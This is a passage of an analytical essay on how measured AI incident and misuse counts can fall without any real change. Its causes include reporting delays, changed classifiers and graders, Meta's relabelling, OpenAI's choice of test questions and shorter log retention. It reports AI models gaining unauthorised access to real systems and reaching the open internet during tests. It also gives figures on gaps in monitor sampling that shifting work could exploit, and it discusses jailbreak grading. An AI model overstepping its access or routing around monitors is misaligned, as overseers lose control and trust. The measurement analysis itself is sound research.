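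Health agencies use more elaborate versions that smooth the delays and give each estimate a margin of error. The delays range from several days for influenza to years for AIDS, according to *Nowcast-It*, a set of tools for making such corrections. All these methods depend on the delays being somewhat regular. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021), a study of Covid-19 deaths, describes finding a "regular time-delay structure" as the central task.

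Nowcasting requires the newest incidents to reach the data about as quickly as the older ones from which the analyst calculated F(d). The analyst also needs a realistic maximum delay. If some incidents take two years to surface and the table covers only three months, the estimates will be too low for every month. Even at 100%, F(d) counts only incidents that somebody eventually reports, so nowcasting can't recover the rest.

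Some kinds of incident come to light faster than others, so a change in the mix of incidents can also distort the estimate. Razakason and colleagues found that events with more deaths entered ACLED sooner, and that events in countries with more restrictive politics and media entered later. If AI incidents behave similarly, then after a mitigation that mainly prevents severe incidents, the remaining ones will take longer on average to enter the data. Suppose half of the 100 monthly incidents are severe, and that 45% of the severe ones and 15% of the mild ones enter the data in the same month, for the usual total of 30. A mitigation then halves the severe incidents. The true total falls to 75, but only about 19 are in the data at the end of the month, and dividing by 0.3 gives an estimate of 63, so a 25% reduction looks like a 38% reduction. Using separate triangles for severe and mild incidents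 would avoid this error.

### When the delay itself changes

Nowcasting goes wrong most seriously when reporting speed changes just as the mitigation begins. Suppose the mitigation does nothing and 100 incidents still occur each month. In April, the share recorded in the same month falls from 30% to 20% because case reviewers are also busy with the launch. At the end of April the data contain 20 incidents. The analyst divides by the old 0.3 to correct for late reports and gets 67, a false fall of a third.

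Equal follow-up time fails in the same way if the follow-up is short, because the comparison is then between 20 incidents after the launch and 30 before it. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If a company hires more reviewers for the launch and the share rises to 40%, the corrected figure is 133, and the mitigation seems to have made things worse. The law can also change how quickly incidents are reported, as NHTSA's longer deadline for the most serious crashes did.

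An analyst can usually distinguish a delay from a real fall in incidents by waiting. At the end of April, a slow queue and a real fall of a third produce identical figures. If April's missing reports have arrived by the end of May, April's count is 60, and dividing by 0.6 gives 100. If incidents really fell by a third, the count is still 40 and the corrected figure is still 67. The wait has to be as long as the delay, so if a company leaves difficult cases in the queue for a year, its analyst will have to wait a year too. Waiting is less useful for a changed classifier, because even years of further data may not distinguish its effect from a real fall.

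Some models are designed to adjust when reporting delays change. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) estimates delays only from recent days, so that older reporting patterns don't affect the estimate. That works for gradual change, but in the first weeks after a sudden change there is very little data on the new delays. A company that logs when each case enters and leaves its review queue could do better, because it can check directly whether the queue slowed down in April.

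### How long the delays are in AI data

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured delays for two kinds of incident in the AI Incident Database. For 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles from 2014 to early 2025, the average delay was 170 days. The paper's fitted curve implies a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of that average. Deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people, had shorter delays. For incidents since 2021, the median was one day, the average was 17 days, and 97.7% became known within four months.

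These figures are probably too optimistic. The database's page *Apps and Summaries* defines reporting lag as the time from the incident to the publication of the first report about it. If Abraham and colleagues used the same dates, their median of one day measures how quickly journalists reported incidents and leaves out the time it took for someone to submit the article and for an editor to accept it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that this manual review improves the records but slows additions.

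Recent delays also look short because the long ones haven't ended yet. An incident from early 2025 that is first reported in 2028 can't appear in data that stop in the autumn of 2025. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, a paper on tracking epidemics, states that an analyst can never observe a delay longer than the time since the event. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took years to enter the record, and some from after 2021 may also take years.

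Abraham and colleagues corrected the last four months of their deepfake series, multiplying the count for the newest month by as much as five to prevent an artificial drop at the end. That maximum seems high. If half of all incidents become known within a day, a factor of about two should be enough, unless the editors' backlog is large. At a factor of five, one extra news story would add five incidents to a series that averaged about 13 a month in 2025. Abraham and colleagues leave delays that change over time, for instance because of new editorial practices, to future research.

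Even a perfect correction for delay would only predict how many incidents the database will eventually contain. Abraham and colleagues compared its self-driving incidents with the collisions that companies must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. From 2019 to early 2025, the database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state's records had up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were weakly correlated (0.12). Shifting one of them by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could still be due to chance.

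When Cruise stopped operating its robotaxis in October 2023, its collisions in the state's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Incidents in the news-based database rose slightly because the suspension itself attracted coverage. The database therefore didn't show the effect of taking the cars off the road, which is about the most reliable mitigation possible, and delay had little to do with it.

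Summaries of the database also mix up the dates when incidents occurred with the dates when they were added. In *AI Incident Roundup*, a series on the database's blog, Atherton (2026) counted 148 new entries from May to July 2026, up 37% from the 108 in an earlier instalment covering November 2025 to January 2026. These counts go by the date when entries were added, so the increase could reflect more incidents, more news coverage or faster editing. Stanford HAI gives annual totals of 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. If these are counts by date of occurrence from one copy of the database, the true rise is probably steeper, because late reports have had an extra year to be added to the 2024 total.

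The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much faster monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software searches the world's news every day for events that are one to four days old, so the newest month is almost complete within days of its end. But the monitor in effect counts incidents by the date the press reports them, so news of a lawsuit over something a chatbot did last year adds an incident this month. The software also stops adding articles to an event after four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A long-running scandal can therefore count several times, which would make a mitigation that came into force during it look less effective than it is.

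AI laboratories' threat reports, which describe misuse the companies have detected and stopped, have much longer and less regular delays. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It came out on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The public therefore learned of the August cases within about six weeks and of the December cases after about nine months. Another Anthropic study analysed 832 accounts the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The first of those bans were at least a year old when the study appeared.

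OpenAI also publishes its cases in batches. Its June 2025 report contained ten case studies from the three months since the previous update, according to Virtualization Review (2025), and further batches followed in February and June 2026. These delays add to the time between the start of the misuse and its detection. That time can be the longest part of the total delay, and the company itself may not know how long it was.

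Nowcasting can't correct a series like this, because the delay depends on when the publisher releases its reports. Anthropic's earlier threat reports appeared in March, August and November 2025, so the gaps were five months, three months and then ten months before the next one. A reader who relied on them in August 2026 would have found no operation that Anthropic had disrupted since the previous November, and might have credited any safeguard the company introduced around then. The reports also omit cases, since Anthropic selects the most notable and novel ones. To measure a trend, outsiders would need the date of every case the company confirmed.

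## Changes to classifiers, graders and labelling rules

Unlike a reporting delay, a new classifier distorts the count for as long as the company uses it. New reviewer instructions, a new grader or a new definition of harm can have equally lasting effects.

Two error rates determine how large the effect is. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful items that a classifier or reviewer flags. Specificity is the share of harmless items that the classifier or reviewer correctly leaves unflagged. If p is the true share of harmful items, the share of all items that gets flagged is:

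q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first product is the harmful items that the classifier catches, and the second is its false alarms.

### How a better classifier lowers the count

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, so p is 0.1%. A company switches from a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.999 to one with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.9995.

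| Per 100,000 conversations | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 90 | 85 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 100 | 50 |
| All flags | 190 | 135 |

Flags fall by 29% with no change in harm. Of the 55 flags that disappear, 50 were false alarms and five were harmful conversations that the new classifier misses. Many companies would gladly make this change, since 63% of the new classifier's flags are correct, compared with 47% before.

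A real mitigation could look worse than this. If the company had kept the old classifier and halved the number of harmful conversations, flags would have fallen only from 190 to 145, or 24%. Even if it had eliminated all harmful conversations, about 100 flags would have remained.

Human review removes most of the problem when reviewers dismiss the false alarms and the company counts only the flags they uphold. The count then falls 6%, from 90 to 85. But reviewers make errors too, and many automated measurements have no second check.

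False alarms matter less when harm is common. The next table applies the same two classifiers to different true rates.

| True share harmful | Flags per 100,000, old | Flags per 100,000, new | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 109 | 58 | −46% |
| 0.1% | 190 | 135 | −29% |
| 1% | 999 | 900 | −10% |
| 10% | 9,090 | 8,545 | −6% |
| 50% | 45,050 | 42,525 | −6% |

Most figures about real users belong near the top of this table, while results from adversarial tests often belong near the bottom. Changing the classifier could therefore cut a company's misuse figures by a third or more while barely affecting its test results.

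The image-sharing platform Pinterest uses a language model every day to label random samples of what its users see and measure how much of it violates policy. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views are violating, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the labelled violations false. Missing a tenth of the real violations lowers the measured rate by only a tenth. Pinterest's engineers therefore write the model's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms.

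Labelling errors raise the measured prevalence of rare violations, so Dobi and colleagues treat unusual rises as suspect until someone has checked them. Falls deserve the same suspicion, because measured prevalence drops each time the engineers improve the instructions and remove some false alarms, even though users see as much violating content as before. The language model's provider may also update it without any decision by Pinterest. To guard against this, Pinterest keeps the same model version where it can and tests every new version against examples that its policy experts have labelled.

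### Correcting for known errors

An analyst who knows the two error rates can turn the formula around and solve for the true rate:

p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models. In the example, the correction gives 0.1% for both classifiers, so the apparent fall disappears.

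The correction is unreliable for rare harms, because it subtracts the expected false alarms from a total that is mostly false alarms. Suppose experts check 10,000 harmless conversations and find that the old classifier flagged 10 of them. Allowing for chance, its true false-alarm rate could be from about 5 to 18 per 10,000. The corrected prevalence could then be from about 0.01% to 0.16%, too wide a range to show whether a mitigation had halved the harm.

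Correcting with out-of-date error rates makes the false fall larger. If the analyst corrects the new classifier's 135 flags with the old classifier's sensitivity and specificity, the estimated rate is 0.039%, which is a false fall of 61%, compared with 29% in the raw flags.

Correcting a measured rate for a classifier's errors can produce an impossible answer. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted pairs of comments from scientific reviews into similar and not similar. A check on 164 pairs put its sensitivity at 0.871 and its specificity at 0.968, which means a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. If it ever labelled fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the correction formula would give a negative number, which the study would replace with zero. This replacement is reasonable when similar pairs are common. But if a classifier with these error rates were used to find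 a harm that affects one conversation in 1,000, about 97% of its flags would be false alarms. If its real false-alarm rate were 3.0% instead of 3.2%, the corrected prevalence would be zero and the harm would seem to have disappeared.

A dashboard that shows almost no incidents is weak evidence of safety unless someone has measured how many incidents the classifier misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge that checked AI agents handling transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known types of failure. In one batch it flagged nothing, and the true failure rate cannot be calculated from zero flags. As a rough illustration, the paper calculates that if such a judge flagged one case in ten, the true failure rate would be between 29% and 56%.

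The analyst also needs the judge's error rates on the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on all of them. A safety update may break that assumption because it changes how the model writes, and the new style may be easier or harder for the judge to grade.

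Pinterest leaves the correction off by default, which keeps its main figure simple. As a rule of thumb, it turns the correction on when the estimated false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of measured prevalence. Dobi and colleagues estimate the error rates from current samples drawn in the same way as the main sample, because a convenient set of old examples may be easier or harder than today's content.

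An easier way to deal with false alarms is to have people check the flagged items. In the example, they would need to read only 190 conversations to find the 90 that are harmful. But estimating sensitivity still takes a lot of work, because the 10 harmful conversations that the classifier missed are among the 99,810 it didn't flag.

None of this helps if the definition of harm changes, because p then means something different. In 2020 Facebook decided that a category of "cruel and insensitive" posts no longer counted as hate speech. Its count of hate speech would have dropped even if reviewers had made no mistakes. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), the company revised its figures for the previous three quarters to match the new definition, so the series remained comparable.

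### Meta's prevalence figures in 2025

Meta estimates the prevalence of several kinds of violation by labelling samples of the content people see (Facebook, 2019), so a change in labelling can change the estimate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) and the three reports that followed show that this happened repeatedly in 2025.

| Quarter of 2025 | What changed | Meta's explanation |
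|---|---|---|
| First | Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce wrongful removals |
| Second | Nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose | Better measurement |
| Second | Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose | Changes to reduce wrongful removals |
| Third | Nudity and violent content rose on both platforms, and bullying rose on Facebook | "Largely" reviewer training and review workflows |
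| Fourth | Nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | Reviewer training and review workflows |
| Fourth | Violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |

Meta blamed measurement for a rise in nudity on Instagram three quarters in a row. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) said that there had been "no actual increase in views" of such content, but gave no figure under the old method that outsiders could use to check this.

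If reviewer training explains the fourth-quarter rise on Instagram, Meta's older figures may have been too low, or its newer ones may be too high. Taking the middle of each range, the rise was from 0.065% to 0.10%. If all of it came from reviewers getting better at recognising violations, and they label hardly any harmless content as violating, then they recognised at most 65% of violations before the training. Meta's earlier reports would have missed at least a third of the problem. If the reviewers instead became too strict, only 35 extra false alarms per 100,000 views would produce the same rise. The phrase "improved reviewer training" suggests the first explanation, but the published numbers fit both.

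Meta's enforcement had also changed. In January 2025 the company had announced that it would reduce mistaken removals. It required its automated systems to be more confident before removing content, and it relied more on user complaints for less serious violations. One would expect these changes to increase violating content somewhat, and Meta acknowledged such an increase for violent content on Facebook. By the third quarter, measured prevalence in that category was about three times its level at the end of 2024. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's part of the rise "largely" to labelling but does not quantify labelling's share.

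Social Media Today, a trade publication, said Meta's explanation made it hard to tell whether the third-quarter rises mattered. It also noted that Meta's own detection of bullying, as opposed to user complaints, had dropped by 20%. Looser enforcement and stricter labelling both raise measured prevalence, so an outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), violent content on Facebook fell by about a fifth in the fourth quarter because of the company's detection technology. That may well be right, but Meta was also changing how its reviewers worked that quarter, and it blamed those changes for the rise in nudity on Instagram. If they also affected the labelling of violent content, the true fall could be larger or smaller than a fifth.

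Meta did disclose the 2025 labelling changes, while many companies don't disclose such changes at all, and it didn't blame measurement for all the bad news. But when it changed the definition of another figure, the share of violations it finds before users report them, it published two quarters of results under both the old and new methods. It didn't do this for the 2025 changes, and as of August 2026 they were missing from its list of corrections, whose newest entry was from August 2024.

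Meta announced a bigger change on 19 March 2026. It was using AI tools to help measure prevalence, and its next reports would reflect this. The same day, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) described the gradual introduction of more advanced AI systems to find and remove violating content. In early tests, one of these systems had found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta was therefore changing both the mitigation and its measurement over the same period. In the next report, it credited language models with a fall in nudity on Facebook, a claim that a later section examines.

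If similar models both remove violating content and label the sample used to measure its prevalence, they may share blind spots. Suppose there are 100 violating views per 100,000, and human labellers recognise 90% of them, so measured prevalence is 90 per 100,000. A new AI system then removes the 40 that it recognises. Human labellers would find 54 of the remaining 60, so measured prevalence would correctly fall by 40%. If the same AI system labelled the sample instead, it would find none of the 60, because they are the ones it doesn't recognise, and measured prevalence would fall to zero.

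Two different models would share only some of their blind spots, so the real error would be smaller. Pinterest reduces the risk by keeping its measuring model independent of the models that enforce its rules. Meta doesn't specify in its announcement whether its measuring tools are separate in this way. It does say that people will continue to measure performance and validate the AI systems, which would help if those people label enough of the sample themselves.

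### OpenAI's tests of sensitive conversations

The choice of test questions can distort a result even if one grader applies the same standard to both models. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that an updated GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer undesired responses in sensitive conversations. That claim rests on several kinds of evidence, some more exposed to this problem than others.

| Reduction in undesired responses | Real traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Automated tests, compared with August's GPT-5 |
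|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 89% (from 73% of responses to 8%) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) |

The automated tests show the largest gains for mental health and emotional reliance, while clinicians saw the largest gain for self-harm. Different baselines could explain this difference, but mental health and emotional reliance are also the two areas for which OpenAI had just built new tests.

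OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Developers have good reason to do this, because a test that every model passes can't show progress. But choosing cases this way favours the newer model through regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

Suppose two models are equally safe, and each has a 10% chance of giving a bad answer to any of 10,000 difficult prompts. A developer collects the roughly 1,000 prompts on which the old model failed and gives them to the new one. The new model fails on about 100, so it appears to be 90% better, but only because the developer chose prompts on which the old model had failed by chance.

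The developer can remove this effect by running the old model again on the finished test, where it too would fail only about 100 times. OpenAI ran its August model on the new tests retrospectively, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). That model gave acceptable answers to 27% of the mental health questions, rather than none, so bad luck in the original answers is probably not the main reason for the improvement.

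If a test is made from the old model's failures and those failures are consistent, running the old model again doesn't remove the bias. Suppose each model has 1,000 prompts on which it always fails, and 500 of these are the same for both models. On a test made from the old model's failures, the old model fails 1,000 times in every run and the new one fails 500 times, so the new model looks twice as safe. A test made from the new model's failures would show the opposite, and a random selection of prompts would show no difference.

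How much better this made the October model look depends on which models' failures OpenAI used. OpenAI refers to "existing models" in the plural, and if the questions came from the failures of several models, the August version would have been at less of a disadvantage. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, the next model, such tests are typically long conversations that already contain bad answers from past models. Those conversations may be especially difficult for the model whose bad answers they contain.

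OpenAI's older tests allow a rough comparison because they predate the August model. On the two new tests, the October model failed 90% and 95% less often than the August model. On the 11 older ones, which cover subjects such as hate, crime and self-harm, the median reduction was 27%. The two older self-harm tests showed reductions of 44% and 47%, and on the extremism test the October model did slightly worse. OpenAI had trained the October model specifically to handle mental health and emotional reliance better. One would expect a larger gain in those areas both from a successful mitigation and from the selection of questions, and these results can't show how much each contributed.

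GPT-5.1 Instant provides a fairer test. If OpenAI left the questions unchanged, it chose them before releasing either this model or the October one, so neither should have had much of an advantage over the other. GPT-5.1 Instant scored slightly worse on mental health than the October model, though still better than the August model. Without the favourable selection, the steady improvement stopped, at least for that one release.

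The clinicians' ratings don't depend on the automated grader, and they show a smaller improvement. The 65% to 80% estimate could still be right, because rating errors can hide part of a real improvement. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Two raters would agree about 75% of the time if each judged 85% of responses correctly and their errors were independent. If the true rate of bad responses fell from 40% to 10%, such raters would report a fall from 43% to 22%, so a 75% reduction would look like a 49% reduction.

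The estimates from real traffic avoid the problem of selected test questions and are the basis of OpenAI's headline claim. But they require the company to find sensitive conversations among vastly more ordinary ones, and OpenAI acknowledges it has to accept some false positives to find enough of them. For example, if its system flagged 70 users in 100,000 and had a specificity of 0.9995, about 50 of the 70 would be false alarms. A stricter filter might change how many conversations OpenAI finds and how difficult they are, which would change the rate of bad responses.

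OpenAI also warns that its prevalence estimates may change materially as it refines its taxonomies. If the definition of an undesired response changed between August and October, that change would account for part of the reduction. OpenAI could rule this out by grading the August traffic again under the October guide, but its post doesn't specify whether it did so. Outsiders can't check the benchmarks either. The software developer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI had published "vanishingly little detail" about what they contain.

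### When graders disagree about the same answers

The first section described two comparisons from Chouldechova and colleagues in which attack success rates were misleading. Their paper gives two conditions that together make a comparison of these rates meaningful. The two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must estimate its quantity well (measurement validity).

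Changing the number of attempts can violate the first condition. An earlier study had given 160 supposedly harmful prompts to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and reported a success rate of 0.31 with one response per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues took 50 responses to each of the same prompts, at a setting that makes the output more random. They counted a prompt as successful if any response was harmful, and got a rate of 0.83. Their grader was not identical to the original, but they expected the two to mostly agree. A developer who switched from the second procedure to the first could report a 63% fall in the success rate without changing the model.

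The prompts may also fail to measure what they are supposed to. One of the 160 is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. If a developer removed the harmless prompts from such a test set just before releasing a new model, the attack success rate would probably fall, because models readily answer harmless questions.

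A grader with good overall accuracy can still give misleading measurements, because their validity depends on both of its error rates. In the earlier example of two equally safe systems that score 0.46 and 0.60, the grader is right 80% of the time on both. If half of all attacks truly succeed, both scores can be reproduced with the formula from the start of this section. The first system scores 0.46 when the grader recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes. The second scores 0.60 when the grader recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures. If the second system were last year's model and the first were its replacement, the new model would seem 23% safer.

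Graders make some errors more often on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for a harmful answer, an error that was rare on other models. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, which tested six leading models in early 2026, nearly had a similar problem. A keyword-based grader would have counted long, explanatory refusals as partial compliance, and five of the study's findings would have been false or reversed. A safety update that teaches a model to explain its refusals could therefore appear to succeed or fail depending on the grader.

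Changing only the format of the questions also affected the results. Five models gave safe answers 83% of the time when the experiment presented a test of social bias as multiple choice, and 99.2% of the time when it asked the same questions without the answer options.

The clearest evidence about graders comes from giving several of them the same responses. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automated graders that published studies commonly use to 2,080 responses from two Llama models under two kinds of attack. For the attack that adds a computed string of characters to the prompt, one of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand.

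| Attack success rate on identical responses | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A developer who used OpenAI's moderation tool before a safety update and the HarmBench classifier afterwards could report that the share of harmful responses fell by 75%, from 7.7% to 1.9%, even if the 520 responses from Llama 3 had not changed. The two graders also rank the models' safety differently, although the human labels show little difference between the models.

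The disagreement arose because the moderation tool has no category for misinformation and flagged many refusals for mentioning bombs or weapons, and because the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes that the human labeller found for Llama 3. Of those 16, 14 were fake news, fake reviews and similar material. Using more misinformation attacks and fewer about bombs would therefore lower the measured rate under either grader.

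Even with the same grader, changing the cut-off can make attacks appear less successful. One of the eight graders scored each response from 1 to 5. When Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more as successful attacks, the success rate was 4.6%. When they counted only 5s, it was 1.3%, a fall of 72%. Some published studies use the stricter rule. The cut-off hardly mattered for another grader, which scored from 0 to 10 but gave nearly every response a score close to one end of the scale.

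The human labels come from one person who could not check every claim, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth. This doesn't matter much for comparing the graders. All eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, nearly all of which were failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which account for all the differences in the rates and include 39 of the 48 attacks that the human labeller considered successful.

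Graders' results can differ far more than this. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that put harmful requests into languages with little training text. The average success rate was 96.0% when a program searched the answers for keywords, and 2.7% when a language model graded them against scoring instructions. A likely reason is that a keyword search counts any answer without a familiar refusal phrase as a success, including nonsense and refusals in another language.

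Developers can test a new defence with several graders. If the improvement appears under all of them, the choice of grader probably didn't create it. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defence, found that its graders agreed only moderately on individual responses, so it reports results under more than one.

Large differences often pass this check. The other attack that Wan and colleagues tested alters the model itself to remove its tendency to refuse. All eight graders scored it as more successful than the added string of characters, by 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the grader and the model. The graders gave contradictory results when the true difference was about one percentage point, and many safety updates to models that already refuse most attacks produce differences of roughly that size.

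## Changes in what is logged, kept and visible

A classifier or grader can only judge records that exist. If a company deletes its logs sooner, or if users move to a service that nobody monitors, the count of harmful events falls even if the definitions, reviewers and software stay the same. Deletion is also harder to correct for than a reporting delay, because nobody can go back and count deleted conversations.

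### How shorter storage lowers the count

A lot of misuse comes to light after the fact, for example when a victim complains or the police make an enquiry. Staff then search the logs, and they can confirm the case only if the conversation is still there. Suppose discovery takes 20 days on average and the delays follow an exponential distribution, which means that an undiscovered case is equally likely to surface on any given day, however old it is. The share of cases that staff can still trace is then:

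share traceable = 1 − e^(−storage time ÷ average delay)

If 1,000 cases of misuse surface each month, staff confirm 777 of them with 30 days of storage and 295 with 7 days. Shortening storage from 30 days to 7 therefore cuts confirmed cases by 62% with no change in misuse.

| Average delay before discovery | Traceable with 30 days of storage | Traceable with 7 days | Fall in confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
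| 2 days | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| 5 days | 100% | 75% | 24% |
| 20 days | 78% | 30% | 62% |
| 60 days | 39% | 11% | 72% |

Storing data for less time therefore hardly affects the detection of misuse that surfaces within a day or two, but most misuse that takes weeks to find goes undetected. The cases that take weeks may well be the serious ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that its classifiers can detect only by examining many requests together.

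The fall can also be gradual, and an analyst could easily mistake it for a mitigation slowly taking effect. If the 7-day limit applies only to new conversations, older ones remain available for up to 30 days. The traceable share then stays at 78% for the first week, drops to 54% by day 15 and reaches 30% on day 30.

The storage period matters less when a classifier flags a conversation quickly, because companies keep flagged material for longer. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes the data of API customers (those who connect their own software to its models) within 30 days, but may keep flagged conversations for two years and the classifiers' scores for seven. If classifiers immediately flag half of the cases that staff would confirm under the 30-day rule, shortening the period to 7 days lowers the number of confirmed cases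 by 31% instead of 62%.

Some real incidents took much longer than 20 days to find. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. One dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, until staff reviewed stored transcripts, according to a letter from a member of the US Congress (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that a larger search then found four cybersecurity tests in which models had reached the open internet. If Anthropic had kept its test records for only 30 days, the April incident would probably never have been counted.

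### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed how long they keep conversations, and not always for safety reasons. Anthropic (2025) updated its consumer terms to extend storage to five years for users who let it train models on their chats. The same year, a court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. That order could have raised the number of confirmed abuse cases, but only if OpenAI let its investigators search the preserved logs.

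One reported change matches the worked example exactly, though the report is doubtful. The website Char claims that Anthropic cut the time it stores API logs from 30 days to 7 in September 2025, but Anthropic's help page still listed 30 days in June 2026.

The largest changes concerned zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and began keeping conversations with them for 30 days. Many businesses objected. Anthropic then announced a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero retention, an option that was still open in November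 according to Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026).

A bank that took up each of these offers would have gone from no storage to 30 days at Anthropic, back to no storage, and then to storage in its own cloud, within about a year. Anthropic's real-time classifiers would have checked the bank's traffic throughout. But Anthropic could look for patterns across many requests only in some of those periods, so it would probably detect more misuse after June and less during the autumn transition. Under the final arrangement, flags go directly to the customer, whose staff can review them. If Anthropic counts only the cases it confirms itself, its figures would also omit these flagged cases.

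OpenAI, by contrast, lets approved customers have their content excluded from its abuse-monitoring logs, which it normally keeps for up to 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed in August 2026 that this would remain possible for its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing checks for these customers look at each interaction separately. A new system, Private Safety Processing, will look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only the type and severity of the suspected misuse.

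OpenAI's staff won't be able to read those conversations unless the customer shares them. A company that kept counting only cases its staff had confirmed would therefore miss nearly all the cases in these conversations. Switching to a count of raw signals would inflate the total instead. In the earlier classifier example, reviewers upheld 90 of 190 flags, so at that rate the company would report more than twice as many cases. Child-safety reports should be less affected, because OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible CSAM for manual review even under zero retention.

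Neither company appears to have published abuse figures that would show the effect of these changes. Anthropic's bans rose from 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, but its transparency page doesn't mention retention. The June rule can't explain much of that rise, because it covered only the last three weeks of the period and only customers who previously had zero retention. The closest thing to a disclosed effect is a statement in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, says the company had seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against its customers, and had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is some evidence that longer storage helps, but "several" is too vague to calculate a rate from.

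Even a full set of figures would be hard to interpret, because the storage rule also affected who used the models. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the 30-day requirement. These probably included banks, law firms and others with sensitive data, whose rates of misuse may differ from those of other customers. A comparison of misuse before and after June would therefore reflect both the new storage rule and the change in customers.

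### Sampling and gaps in the log

A company that stores everything may still examine only a small part of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its staff's use of its models. One monitor examines 25% of potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal API traffic in which a model uses tools (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

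When sampling rates differ this much, a change in working habits can look like a change in safety. If agents take 1,000 harmful actions a month, all in the category with 25% sampling, the monitor examines about 250 of them. If staff then move the same work to software in the 0.2% category, the monitor examines about two, and the count falls by 99%.

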